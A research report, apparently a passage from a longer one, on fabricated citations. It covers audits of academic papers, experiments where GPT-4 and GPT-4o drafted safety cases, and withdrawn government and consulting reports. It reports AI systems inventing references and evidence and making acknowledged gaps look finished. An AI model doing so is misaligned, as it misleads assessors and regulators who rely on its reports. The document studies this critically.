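| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 230,000 |
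| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 40,000 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 3.0 million |
| All four | 0.31% | 12,738 | 4.1 million |

That is about one reference in 325. If August was a typical month, the rate for all of 2025 was about 0.3%. Nearly two thirds of the count comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample of papers, so the total depends heavily on how well that sample represents the archive.

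Two features of the method lower the estimate. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title that several papers cite consistently, so an invented reference can pass once enough authors have copied it. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as a shift towards sources that databases cover poorly, would raise the estimate.

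The pattern of the increase suggests that language models are the main cause. The rate climbed fastest from mid-2024 and was highest in social science and computer science, where authors use AI heavily. It was also higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, both across arXiv's subfields (a correlation of 0.44) and across individual papers. Small teams and less experienced authors also had higher rates. On arXiv, papers with hallucinated citations had last-named authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than their counterparts on comparable papers.

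### Audits that check suspects by hand

Other researchers identify individual false references, which takes far more work. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched for 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 research assistants spent about a month checking. Just over half were real publications, and another 19% were websites or other non-academic sources. Only 739 (29%) were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with seriously wrong details.

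Two other audits confirmed an even smaller share of flagged items. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a nonexistent reference in 10% of the papers their software flagged, and *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed that 30 of 464 suspect references, or 6%, did not exist. Counting automatic flags would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no false citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025. Some of the 38 reworded the title of a real paper that was still identifiable, so not all are fabricated in the sense used here.

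In biomedicine, the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues covered papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives its results by year. The share of papers with at least one failure rose in all four audits:

| Audit | Earlier share of papers | Latest share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues, computational linguistics | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
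| Xu and colleagues, AI and security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Bienz and colleagues, high-performance computing | 0% (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
| Topaz and colleagues, biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |

In the linguistics audit, the number of affected papers rose from 20 to 275, 154 of them from one conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* found a similar increase at the main computing education conference, from 3 hallucinated references in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

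The AI and security figures suggest that language models aren't responsible for every bad reference. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers were affected in every year from 2020 to 2024, so the earlier rate accounts for more than half of the 2025 figure. The absence of affected papers in the 2021 high-performance computing proceedings doesn't contradict this. The four proceedings contain only a few hundred papers, of which about three would have been affected at the earlier rate, so finding none could be luck.

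The latest shares are hard to compare because the audits define failure differently. Sakai and colleagues count a citation as a failure if they can't find the paper, or if they find a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the page numbers, are wrong. Xu and colleagues judge mainly by the title. Sakai and colleagues also checked only citations that mentioned arXiv or their field's own conferences, so they would have missed an invented journal article.

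### A large disagreement about biomedical papers

The biggest discrepancy is between two audits that used much the same archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central, or about one reference in 370, while the *Lancet* audit found about one in 24,000, a rate some 65 times lower. Timing explains part of the gap, because the *Lancet* figure averages over three years in which the problem grew. But the share of affected papers in 2025 was only about twice the average for the whole period, which leaves a roughly thirtyfold difference.

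The most likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, the number that the main biomedical database gives each paper (HealthDay, *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, 2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no such number, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if someone, or some software, had attached a real paper's number to it. Most fabricated references were probably among the 28 million or so that the audit left out.

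Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. Their audit is good evidence that the problem grew about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026, but it doesn't reliably show how large the problem is.

Estimates for NeurIPS 2025 also differ. GPTZero found false citations in 1.1% of the papers it checked. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a later automated audit by Russinovich and colleagues that found at least two likely fabricated citations in roughly 5% of papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. That rate is over four times GPTZero's, even though the later audit required two false citations per paper instead of one. Either GPTZero missed most of the affected papers or the later audit wrongly flagged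 many, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

### What the false citations look like

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* sorted GPTZero's 100 false citations from NeurIPS by their most obvious fault:

| Main fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 |
| A working identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholder text | 2 |
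| A plausible title that fits the field but doesn't exist | 1 |

One of the placeholder citations listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Most were harder to spot because they named real conferences and had technical titles that suited the topic.

The paper also recorded a second fault for each citation. For another 29, this was an identifier that led to the wrong paper, which brings the total to 33. A reader who clicked one of these links would reach a genuine paper and would have to compare its title with the citation to notice the problem. The paper emphasizes that all 100 citations combined several faults. This finding is less striking because the categories overlap, since a wholly invented citation nearly always has a plausible title, and because one person did all the coding.

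Wholly invented works were less common in computing education. Of the 30 hallucinated references in *Testing Our Foundations*, 13 matched no known publication, and the other 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors. One gave the correct title, conference and identifier but listed three well-known researchers in the field who had no part in the paper. Such a reference does less damage than an invented study because a reader could still find the right paper, but it suggests that the citing author never opened the source.

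### What reviewers, moderators and journals caught

Three to five experts reviewed each NeurIPS paper, but the 100 false citations still got past them, including the two with placeholder text. This doesn't show how often reviewers catch false citations, because nobody counted the ones in papers that reviewers rejected or authors corrected.

Reviewers may not be looking for fake citations. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, and because people tend to overstate their own diligence, the true share who check thoroughly could be lower.

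Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring how many nonexistent citations moderation catches. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found a hallucination rate of 2.2% by August 2025, more than four times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Still, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations got past moderation. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so they probably rejected the manuscripts for other faults.

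The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The true figure is slightly lower if some of the unmatched references were real but unindexed works, since authors had no reason to remove those. Rates of hallucinated references were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

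Peer review seems to remove some nonexistent citations. In a study by Sakai and colleagues, software flagged at least one citation in 30% of the submissions that authors had made public before the 2025 ACL conference, compared with 18% of the papers in the final proceedings. But only about a sixth of submissions were public, and most flags are false alarms.

A dedicated citation check can find errors that reviewers missed. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers. The organisers announced that they would reject these papers, and ACL updated its statement to add that they must go through the normal resubmission process.

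Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles at the time of the *Lancet* audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

### Why a missing paper doesn't prove that AI invented it

None of these audits involved observing anyone use a language model. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Bienz and colleagues found no paper that acknowledged using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use. This is weak evidence that AI was not used, because disclosures may be incomplete. One paper that disclosed using AI only for grammar cited a real source through a link containing "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which ChatGPT adds to its links.

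People also produced untraceable references before AI tools were common. Xu and colleagues found that a 2022 security paper cited a 2021 conference article called "Heimdallr". They searched the conference's entire proceedings and did not find it.

A garbled reference to a real work can look fabricated. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite a well-known paper, AugMix, under a subtitle it never had. Xu and colleagues traced the error to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, where the "cite" button supplied the wrong title. The researchers who cited AugMix this way had apparently trusted an official-looking source.

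Databases can also spread references to works that never existed. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that nobody wrote, and more than one published paper cites it. An author could copy such an entry by hand without using AI. As these entries accumulate, they weaken the audits, because a program that finds the title in a database may classify the reference as real.

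### What carries over to engineering records

The 0.3% rate can't be applied to safety cases because it depends on how researchers write, what public databases contain and what journals check, all of which are different for a safety case. Telling an invented document from a private one is hard in published research and harder in engineering. Xu and colleagues came across a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that several papers cited but that wasn't in any database or journal archive. They suspected that it was an internal or restricted paper, but still had to class it as untraceable. An outside assessor without access to a manufacturer's files can't trace any of its genuine test reports either.

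The manufacturer itself could check, if it keeps a complete register of its documents. It could use Zhao and colleagues' method and compare the share of untraceable references in safety cases from before and after it adopted AI drafting. It would have to look up each reference in the register as it stood when the author signed the safety case. Otherwise, stale references in older safety cases would inflate the baseline and could hide a real increase in fabrication.

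If a manufacturer has issued 300 reports numbered in sequence, an AI system's invented reference to TR-145 will match a real report, perhaps one about the paint on a different machine. Searching the register for the number would not reveal the error. An assessor would have to open the report, or at least compare its title with the claim, and the journal audits give little reason to assume that a reviewer would do so unprompted.

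## Studies of safety cases and hazard analyses drafted by AI

A manufacturer can look up a cited report in its own files, but researchers who study AI-drafted safety cases rarely have such files. The main experiments therefore used an easier test, in which a language model recreated a safety case that people had already written and researchers measured how closely the two agreed. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Repeating the experiments with better models would still not reveal fabricated references, because the methods don't include checking the evidence.

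### Thirty-two drafts of two safety cases

Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 recreate two small safety cases from academic papers, one for an X-ray machine similar to an airport body scanner and one for software that judges road conditions from the sound of a car's tyres. The prompts varied in whether they included information about the system and whether they included the rules of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The researchers ran each of the four resulting kinds of prompt four times per system, producing 32 drafts.

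Three assessors rated how well each draft matched the original. They also rated its "reasonability", meaning whether the elements GPT-4 added could plausibly have been in the original. A program then compared the text of the two versions.

| Average score | X-ray machine | Tyre software |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the original (1 best, 5 worst) | 3.38 | 3.0 |
| Reasonability (1 best, 5 worst) | 2.31 | 2.69 |
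| Text similarity (1 = closest) | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The similarity score did not reflect the assessors' judgment. For the tyre software, the prompt with the least information produced the worst match rating (3.5) but the highest text similarity (0.90). The prompt with the most information produced the best rating (2.5) and almost the same similarity (0.895).

In one X-ray draft, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with safety standards and cited "Compliance certification documents" and "Training records and operation manuals" as evidence. The prompt for that draft gave no background information about the machine, so GPT-4 had no information on whether anyone had certified it. Sivakumar and colleagues call the additions valid and present them as a sign that a model can supply things a human author missed.

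The additions are sensible as a list of evidence to gather, but in a finished safety case an assessor would take them to mean that the certificates exist. If the certificates didn't exist, the reference would be fabricated, and it would have raised the reasonability score.

The human originals are also hard to check. The X-ray case cites "Testing results" twice, with no document number, version or date. The tyre case cites "Out of distribution detection", which is a technique rather than a piece of evidence. Nobody could look up either, so comparing a draft with these originals could not show how many of the draft's references were fabricated.

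### Filling in a template

Many authors start from an assurance case pattern, a template with blanks for details such as the system's name and its hazards. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a small triangle marks an element whose wording is still general. An author or a model can use this symbol to show that the specific evidence is still to come.

Odu (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could fill in such patterns for four systems. The main experiments used eight kinds of prompt with five runs of each, which produced 320 drafts. Half of the prompts included a description of the system. The table shows median scores for GPT-4o with two prompts that differed only in whether they included this description:

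| System | Text similarity, with description | Text similarity, without | Exact match, with description | Exact match, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Underwater robot | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Infusion pump | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Messaging software | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Without the description, similarity fell sharply for the pump but hardly at all for the aircraft system. The pattern may have supplied most of the aircraft text, or the published original may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Exact matches didn't fall for any system, probably because much of the matching text came from the pattern.

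Two of the eight prompts, which produced 80 of the 320 drafts, included instructions to remove the markers for unfilled elements and replace general wording with "system specific or concrete information", but left out the system description. A model that followed these instructions had to rely on memory or make something up. An engineer who tells a drafting agent to leave no blanks would create the same pressure.

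Even with a description, a model may fill gaps that the human authors left open. The original case for the underwater robot had 24 elements. GPT-4 Turbo's version had 18. GPT-4o's had 42, partly because it developed two goals that the human authors had marked as undeveloped. Odu attributes the difference in size partly to the pattern, which didn't specify how many copies of some elements to create.

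An assessor would want to know whether the description contained evidence for the two new branches. If it did, GPT-4o improved on the original. If not, GPT-4o made two acknowledged gaps look like a finished argument. Odu doesn't discuss which happened.

Two raters scored 40 of the drafts for reasonability, giving GPT-4o an average of 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, where 3 means "moderately reasonable". Odu warns that models may hallucinate but doesn't count how often they did.

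In a separate test, the prompts gave the models no pattern, example or description. Some of the drafts had no identifiers for their elements, and in one draft, GPT-4o used seven different abbreviations for solutions. Without consistent identifiers, an assessor can't easily trace an item of evidence to the claim it supports.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments* (Zambou Zambou, 2025) proposes having a small model, Llama-3-8B, write the safety case from safety analyses and system descriptions that the user supplies. This removes one cause of fabrication, but a safety analysis mainly identifies what could go wrong and doesn't show that anyone tested the remedy.

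### The Baidu Apollo comparison

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a new safety case by hand and then asked GPT-4o to produce its own version. Baidu Apollo is an open-source system for self-driving cars, and the safety case covered the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. Their case had 38 elements, including 15 goals, 6 strategies and 5 solutions.

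GPT-4o made five attempts with a pattern, a worked example and detailed information about the system, and another five with a short prompt that did little more than name the component.

| Average score (1 = identical) | Detailed prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Text similarity | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The paper doesn't show what GPT-4o wrote in its solution nodes or report any check that the cited evidence existed. All three scores compare text, so a draft that cited nonexistent reports in the expected words would score as well as one that cited real reports.

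The evidence behind the hand-made case is also unclear. Its supporting records include integration test results "indicating satisfactory system safety", but the paper includes neither the results nor a reference to them. The researchers had no access to the driving and simulation data needed to study the effects of changes, and assumed that nobody had detected any erroneous behaviour. One requirement limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to 0.001 metres. That seems far too strict for predicting how a pedestrian will move, so a genuine test report would probably have shown a failure.

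Two of the researchers reviewed the hand-made case against nine criteria and gave it an average score of 1.28, where 1 was the best. The criteria included structure, counter-evidence and clarity, but not the audit of the evidence, which Yu and colleagues also left out of their summary of the review process.

If GPT-4o had copied the hand-made safety case word for word, it would have received a perfect score, even though the copy would have included a reference to test results that readers can't find.

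### Elements and links

These text scores also give little information about whether a draft attaches each piece of evidence to the right claim. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, examined this for drafts from the two earlier projects. They paired elements in each draft with elements in the human original, then compared the links between the paired elements.

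| | Drafts from Sivakumar and colleagues | Drafts from Odu's project |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human elements with a partner (node recall) | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on links (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the models captured content more reliably than structure. Their evidence on content is weak, because their definition of a pair sets no minimum similarity. If a human-written case has 10 elements and a draft has 12, all 10 can be paired even if the texts have nothing in common. Recall then depends only on how many elements each version has.

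The reported figures fit this explanation. Drafts from the first project averaged 16.2 elements, compared with 11.5 in the originals, so nearly every human-written element could be matched to one in the draft. Drafts from the second averaged 17.1 elements, compared with 24.2 in the originals, and this ratio of 0.71 is close to the reported recall of 0.75. The average text similarities were only 0.04 and 0.10.

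The link scores are also hard to interpret. The original collections didn't record links for the generated drafts, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer them afterward. Some of the wrong links may come from that inference, and pairing the wrong elements would make even a correct link look wrong. The scores therefore don't show how often a model creates an unsupported reference by attaching real evidence to the wrong claim, such as citing TR-88 for the strength of the press's cage.

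Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained classifiers to tell generated cases from human ones, and report an F1 of about 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall. The test set had 61 generated cases and 11 human ones, so a program that always answered "generated" would be right 61 times out of 72 (a precision of about 0.85) and miss no generated cases (a recall of 1). Its F1 would be

2 × 0.85 × 1 ÷ (0.85 + 1) ≈ 0.92

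The best classifiers beat this headline figure, getting about 97% of cases right (70 of 72), compared with 61 by guessing. They had clearly learned some difference between the two groups, but it may not have been authorship. Of the 46 human-written cases in the full collection, 39 were for drones and had a different format from the generated cases. Ikhwantri and Marijan also acknowledge that the classifiers may have picked up traces of the step that inferred the links.

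They suggest using such a classifier to flag cases for closer human inspection. That could help an assessor decide where to look, but knowing that a model wrote a safety case wouldn't show whether TR-88 exists.

### The NASA review

The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety assurance suggests that AI could generate certification documents. Partly in response to such ideas, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined the evidence in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which reported testing whether the proposed use was effective.

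In four works, researchers quizzed a model about assurance cases. In one, Sivakumar and colleagues put 19 questions about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to GPT-4, such as how many kinds of element the notation has. The average score was 1.44, where 1 means completely accurate, and they called this an A. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals available online. They also warn against confusing a diagram with the thing it represents. A model may correctly answer that GSN draws a solution as a circle, yet be unable to judge whether a press is safe.

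Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce something people had written. Graydon and Lehman point out that the originals came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating text from its training data. The originals were also small academic examples that lacked much of what real aviation standards require, so they may not have been worth reproducing.

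The first objection doesn't apply to the Baidu Apollo experiment, because the researchers wrote the original themselves and GPT-4o couldn't have seen it in training. But the second objection is fairly strong here, because the original refers to test results that the paper doesn't show.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that AI tools can draft full safety arguments in any field. They regard the tools as "experimental" and think that using them could reduce safety or fail to save money. They list 14 questions that researchers still need to answer, including how the tools affect the quality of references to evidence and whether people who use them will still notice evidence against a claim.

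Researchers disagree about how much time AI drafting saves because they differ on which part of the work takes the most time. According to Odu, writing the Apollo case by hand took about two months, including time spent learning about the system. Odu suggests having a model write the first draft and experts correct it. Graydon and Lehman reply that thinking is the hard part, and that automation may save little more than typing.

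The Apollo results give them some support. The detailed prompt included material that the researchers had produced while writing their own case, so much of the difficult work was done before GPT-4o started. With the short prompt, its drafts had little in common with the original. The better result therefore depended on two months of human work. The short-prompt drafts may still have been useful, because there is more than one way to argue that a system is safe.

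The review dates from May 2025, and some of it concerns what models could do then. For instance, Graydon and Lehman expected models to struggle with unusual cases, and newer models may do much better. Their objections to the tests don't depend on which model is being tested. The lack of good evidence for AI drafting also doesn't show that human drafting is better. Graydon and Lehman say AI drafting should be compared with the available alternatives, which include people working from checklists. None of these experiments compared how often people and models cite evidence that doesn't exist.

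### Using models to find weaknesses

Six of the 14 works proposed using models to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument or its conclusion. In one, researchers used a model to look for defeaters for 58 statements in a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors compared the model's suggestions with an existing list of defeaters, and the researchers reported that the model had completely identified more than half of those on the list.

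Using a model to look for defeaters is safer in one respect than using it to draft. If the model raises a false doubt about the press, an engineer wastes some time investigating it, whereas if it invents a test report, the safety case relies on a test that nobody ran. A model looking for defeaters could still invent a reference, such as an accident report on a similar press, but this would probably lead to an unnecessary precaution instead of a missing one.

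Missed defeaters are a greater concern, because a team might take a short list as a sign that the argument is sound. Graydon and Lehman also ask whether the search adds to hazard analysis or replaces it. Some published defeaters are equipment failures, such as a loss of power, which a hazard analysis might be expected to identify.

Finding defeaters is only one part of reviewing a safety case. Yu and colleagues surveyed existing uses of language models for assurance cases and found that none automated the whole review, so people still do most of it.

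### Hazard analysis

Researchers have also begun to use language models for hazard analysis, which identifies the dangers a safety case must address. In the Baidu Apollo study, though, people did the analysis. They listed five functions of the prediction component and put "wrongly" in front of each to produce five possible malfunctions, such as wrongly predicting an obstacle's future position. They then derived four safety goals from these malfunctions.

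The list contains no malfunction in which a correct prediction arrives too late. GPT-4o received material based on this analysis, and a draft that matched the hand-made case perfectly would have the same omission. Checking the draft's references wouldn't reveal the omission, as with hazard H-4 in the press example.

A model could be useful for suggesting hazards, because an engineer can often judge a suggestion by thinking about the machine. She doesn't need a document to see that a press's belts might catch someone's hands. But hazard records also contain facts that someone has to measure or look up, such as the half second a hand takes to reach the belts. If a model invented that figure, the stopping limit based on it would be arbitrary.

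To study AI-assisted hazard analysis properly, researchers would therefore need to score how many real hazards the model finds separately from how many of its figures, standards and accident reports can be traced to a real source, because a model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### How to count invented evidence

None of these experiments reports how many of a model's references to evidence were fabricated. They also used academic examples, so they can't show how often such references reach an assessor in a real safety case.

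Researchers could measure the first of these directly by giving a model a complete set of records for a system with one essential item removed. For the press, they could leave out TR-88 and ask for a safety case. A good draft would mark the goal about stopping times as undeveloped or request the missing report, rather than cite a report that isn't in the records or one that doesn't support the claim. A second version of the test could include stopping times for version 2.3 of the software when the press runs version 2.4, to check whether the model flags that the evidence doesn't apply. Engineers could do the same tasks to provide a human baseline.

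A few successful trials wouldn't be enough. If a model invented a report in 5% of such cases, the chance that it would invent none in 20 independent trials is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until 59 trials, and a large safety case may give a model many more than 59 opportunities to invent a report.

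## Reports withdrawn or corrected over fabricated sources

Invented sources have already appeared in finished documents from governments and consulting firms. Several of these documents had passed a formal review. The drafting experiments didn't measure invented evidence.

### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, regularly surveys cyber threats. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, mostly using open sources. Its footnotes cite primary sources where possible to support the agency's analysis, so a reader who doubts a statement has to start with the footnotes.

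Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, thought many passages in two reports by the EU's cyber agency sounded inconclusive, and found that many of the source links didn't work. In one of the reports, 26 of the 492 footnotes (5.3%) were incorrect, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on the magazine Der Spiegel.

Some of the 26 links could be stale, because web pages move. The researchers suspected an AI system because of details in the addresses. One link to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A model could easily have put the address together from familiar parts. This is good evidence that the link was fabricated, but heise doesn't report how many of the others had similar signs.

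Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said, "All it would have taken was one click." One random click would have had only a 5% chance of finding a bad footnote, but 50 would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one. The report's acknowledgements thank three outside networks for their "feedback and validation", which evidently didn't include checking enough of the footnotes.

ENISA told Der Spiegel that there had been "human errors" and that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". If that is accurate, a model can damage references even when its only task is to polish the text. Staff may instead have used AI more heavily than the agency knew or acknowledged. The drafts and prompts could settle this, but they aren't public.

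The threat report now ends with a log of two edits, in December 2025 and January 2026, both described only as "References edited". In January 2026, ENISA also added a notice to the second report, on public administration (ENISA, 2025), that it had corrected "some broken links and typos". ENISA did not mention AI or identify the changed footnotes in either note, so someone who relied on an earlier version would have to compare it with the corrected one line by line.

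In April 2026 the agency adopted an AI policy that requires people to verify the references and footnotes in every public report and to acknowledge any use of AI (ENISA, 2026). Staff and contractors may not use AI to draft significant portions of public documents. They must also keep their prompts "where applicable", which would help to answer the question that the 2025 reports left open.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

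South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The draft set out national priorities for AI and proposed new bodies to regulate the technology. In *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), News24 reports that it reviewed all 67 references and found that at least six didn't exist.

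That is 9% of the list. Some entries were submissions to a government inquiry or other material not presented as academic, so the share of cited journal articles that were invented was higher. News24 couldn't establish the exact number.

Its journalists looked for the cited journals and articles, then wrote to editors. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* replied that the journal had never published the cited article, or anything by an author named Burman. Editors at two other journals couldn't find the articles attributed to their journals. A fourth journal, the "AI Policy Journal", doesn't seem to exist.

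The department responsible first described the problem as "minor referencing discrepancies" that didn't affect the policy's substance. On 27 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. Malatsi called unverified AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation, which was an inference rather than an account from the drafters.

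The department's first response is somewhat reasonable. A proposal for an AI safety institute can be sensible even if the article cited beside it is fake, because people can debate the proposal on its merits. The same defence would be much weaker for a safety case. Debate can't establish how quickly a press stops, so a claim about its stopping time is unsupported if the cited test report doesn't exist.

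The government later suspended four officials, some of them from the Department of Home Affairs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1467* links the case to a Home Affairs white paper that reportedly also contained fabricated sources.

### Deloitte's reports in Australia and Canada

In August 2025, the Australian Financial Review raised concerns about a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Academics alleged that the report contained fake references and fabricated quotations. In September, Deloitte confirmed in an email to the finance department, quoted by iAfrica, that generative AI had produced errors in "certain citations". The firm published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee.

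Deloitte's second case was a 526-page report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador on how to address a shortage of nurses and doctors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes several fake studies attributed to real researchers. The news outlet The Independent exposed them in November 2025, and Deloitte reissued the report with corrected citations. Neither iAfrica nor Paoli gives a count of failed references for either Deloitte report, so there is no rate to compare with ENISA's.

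A real researcher's name makes a fake study more convincing to most readers, but that researcher can spot the fake at once because she knows what she has written. Similarly, if a safety case names the engineer who signed TR-88, an assessor can ask that engineer about the test.

Government tender terms in Canada have since changed, according to iAfrica. Bidders must disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government may assess the risks before or after it awards the contract. A client could use these disclosures to decide which reports to check more closely. But a firm could disclose all its AI use and still deliver a report that cites an invented study, because the duty covers the use of AI, not the accuracy of references. A client could check the references directly by asking for a copy of every cited source.

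### When the source changes and the claim stays

An issuer can also correct a document by finding a new source for the old claim. In May 2025, the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, which cited nonexistent papers. In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) found that the updated version replaced the fake citations with sources that backed its findings and reworded some of the findings.

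In 2024, Alaska's education department described the false citations in one of its documents as "placeholders". Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024) reports that the department replaced a nonexistent article in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* with a real one from the *Malaysian Online Journal of Educational Technology*.

The new source may well support the claim, but it can't have been the basis for it if the authors found the source afterward. Authors who search only for support also tend to miss evidence against the claim. If a manufacturer replaced the missing TR-88 with another report, an assessor should ask why nobody cited that report in the first place and whether its tests covered the software now in the press.

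In another US case, the law required evidence that may not have existed. In June 2026 the US health department issued funding notices for a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring all grantees to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how the body functions in health. By law, three quarters of the programme's money must go to repeating approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The department acknowledged in its notice a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy.

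The notices offered seven citations in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes how a lawyer for organisations suing the department checked each one:

| Result | Citations |
|---|---|
| No such article exists | 2 |
| Real authors, but the named journal never published the article | 3 |
| Not challenged | 2 |

The lawyers found real articles with titles similar to those in the three misattributed citations, but the articles didn't support the department's claims. One, cited on adolescents' sexual decisions, was about infection rates among adults with multiple partners. Correcting the journal names would therefore have left the claims unsupported.

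In an opinion on 19 August, the judge called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge inferred this from the errors rather than from an admission by the department. Crosscheck argues that the fabrications appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. This is plausible, but all seven citations concerned body literacy, so they don't show whether the department was more careful elsewhere in the notices.

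### Safety and engineering filings

The clearest case in a safety filing comes from nuclear licensing, although the bad references were in an objection rather than in the operator's documents. In 2025, Holtec asked for more time to comply fully with a fire protection standard at its Palisades nuclear plant. Twelve days after the official notice, an opponent without a lawyer filed a 185-page petition. A 428-page version followed in September on behalf of him and 12 other people.

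In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2025), the licensing board found the petitions "replete with" citations and quotations that failed its accuracy requirements. Both versions of the petition included a leftover sentence offering to format a section "for insertion directly into your petition", which is how a chatbot might end a reply.

When a quotation wasn't at the cited place, the judges at first searched the rest of the document for it. They weren't obliged to, but they did so because the petitioner had no lawyer and the commission had no earlier decisions on AI-generated filings. They lost patience before they were halfway through the first petition and warned that they wouldn't be so accommodating again. Even a reader with the right document and a search function can spend a long time confirming that a quotation isn't there.

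The board had warned everyone in early August that whoever signs a filing certifies its references, even if AI helped to write it. The longer petition arrived a month later with the same kinds of error. The board formally admonished the petitioner and ended the proceeding, which the petitioners had already asked to leave. The board didn't try to establish whether AI or carelessness had caused each error, because the person who signs is responsible either way.

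There seems to be no well-documented example of AI-invented evidence in an operator's own safety case, and no engineering regulator seems to have published a disciplinary decision over AI-invented references. NSPE, a US society of professional engineers, has discussed an engineer who seals a report drafted with AI, but only as an ethics scenario. RICS Land Journal, a surveyors' magazine, calls the risk of invented material in planning applications "extremely high", but acknowledges that neither of its two examples is a planning case. US agencies have begun trying out AI for environmental impact statements. The public can read these statements, so any invented sources in them would be more likely to be noticed.

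### Who was in a position to check

Outsiders reported the invented sources in the ENISA, South African and Deloitte cases. When internal reviewers catch an invented source, the author removes it before publication and the error never becomes public. The known cases, including one where a national Cabinet approved the document, therefore can't be used to estimate how often invented sources occur or how often reviews miss them.

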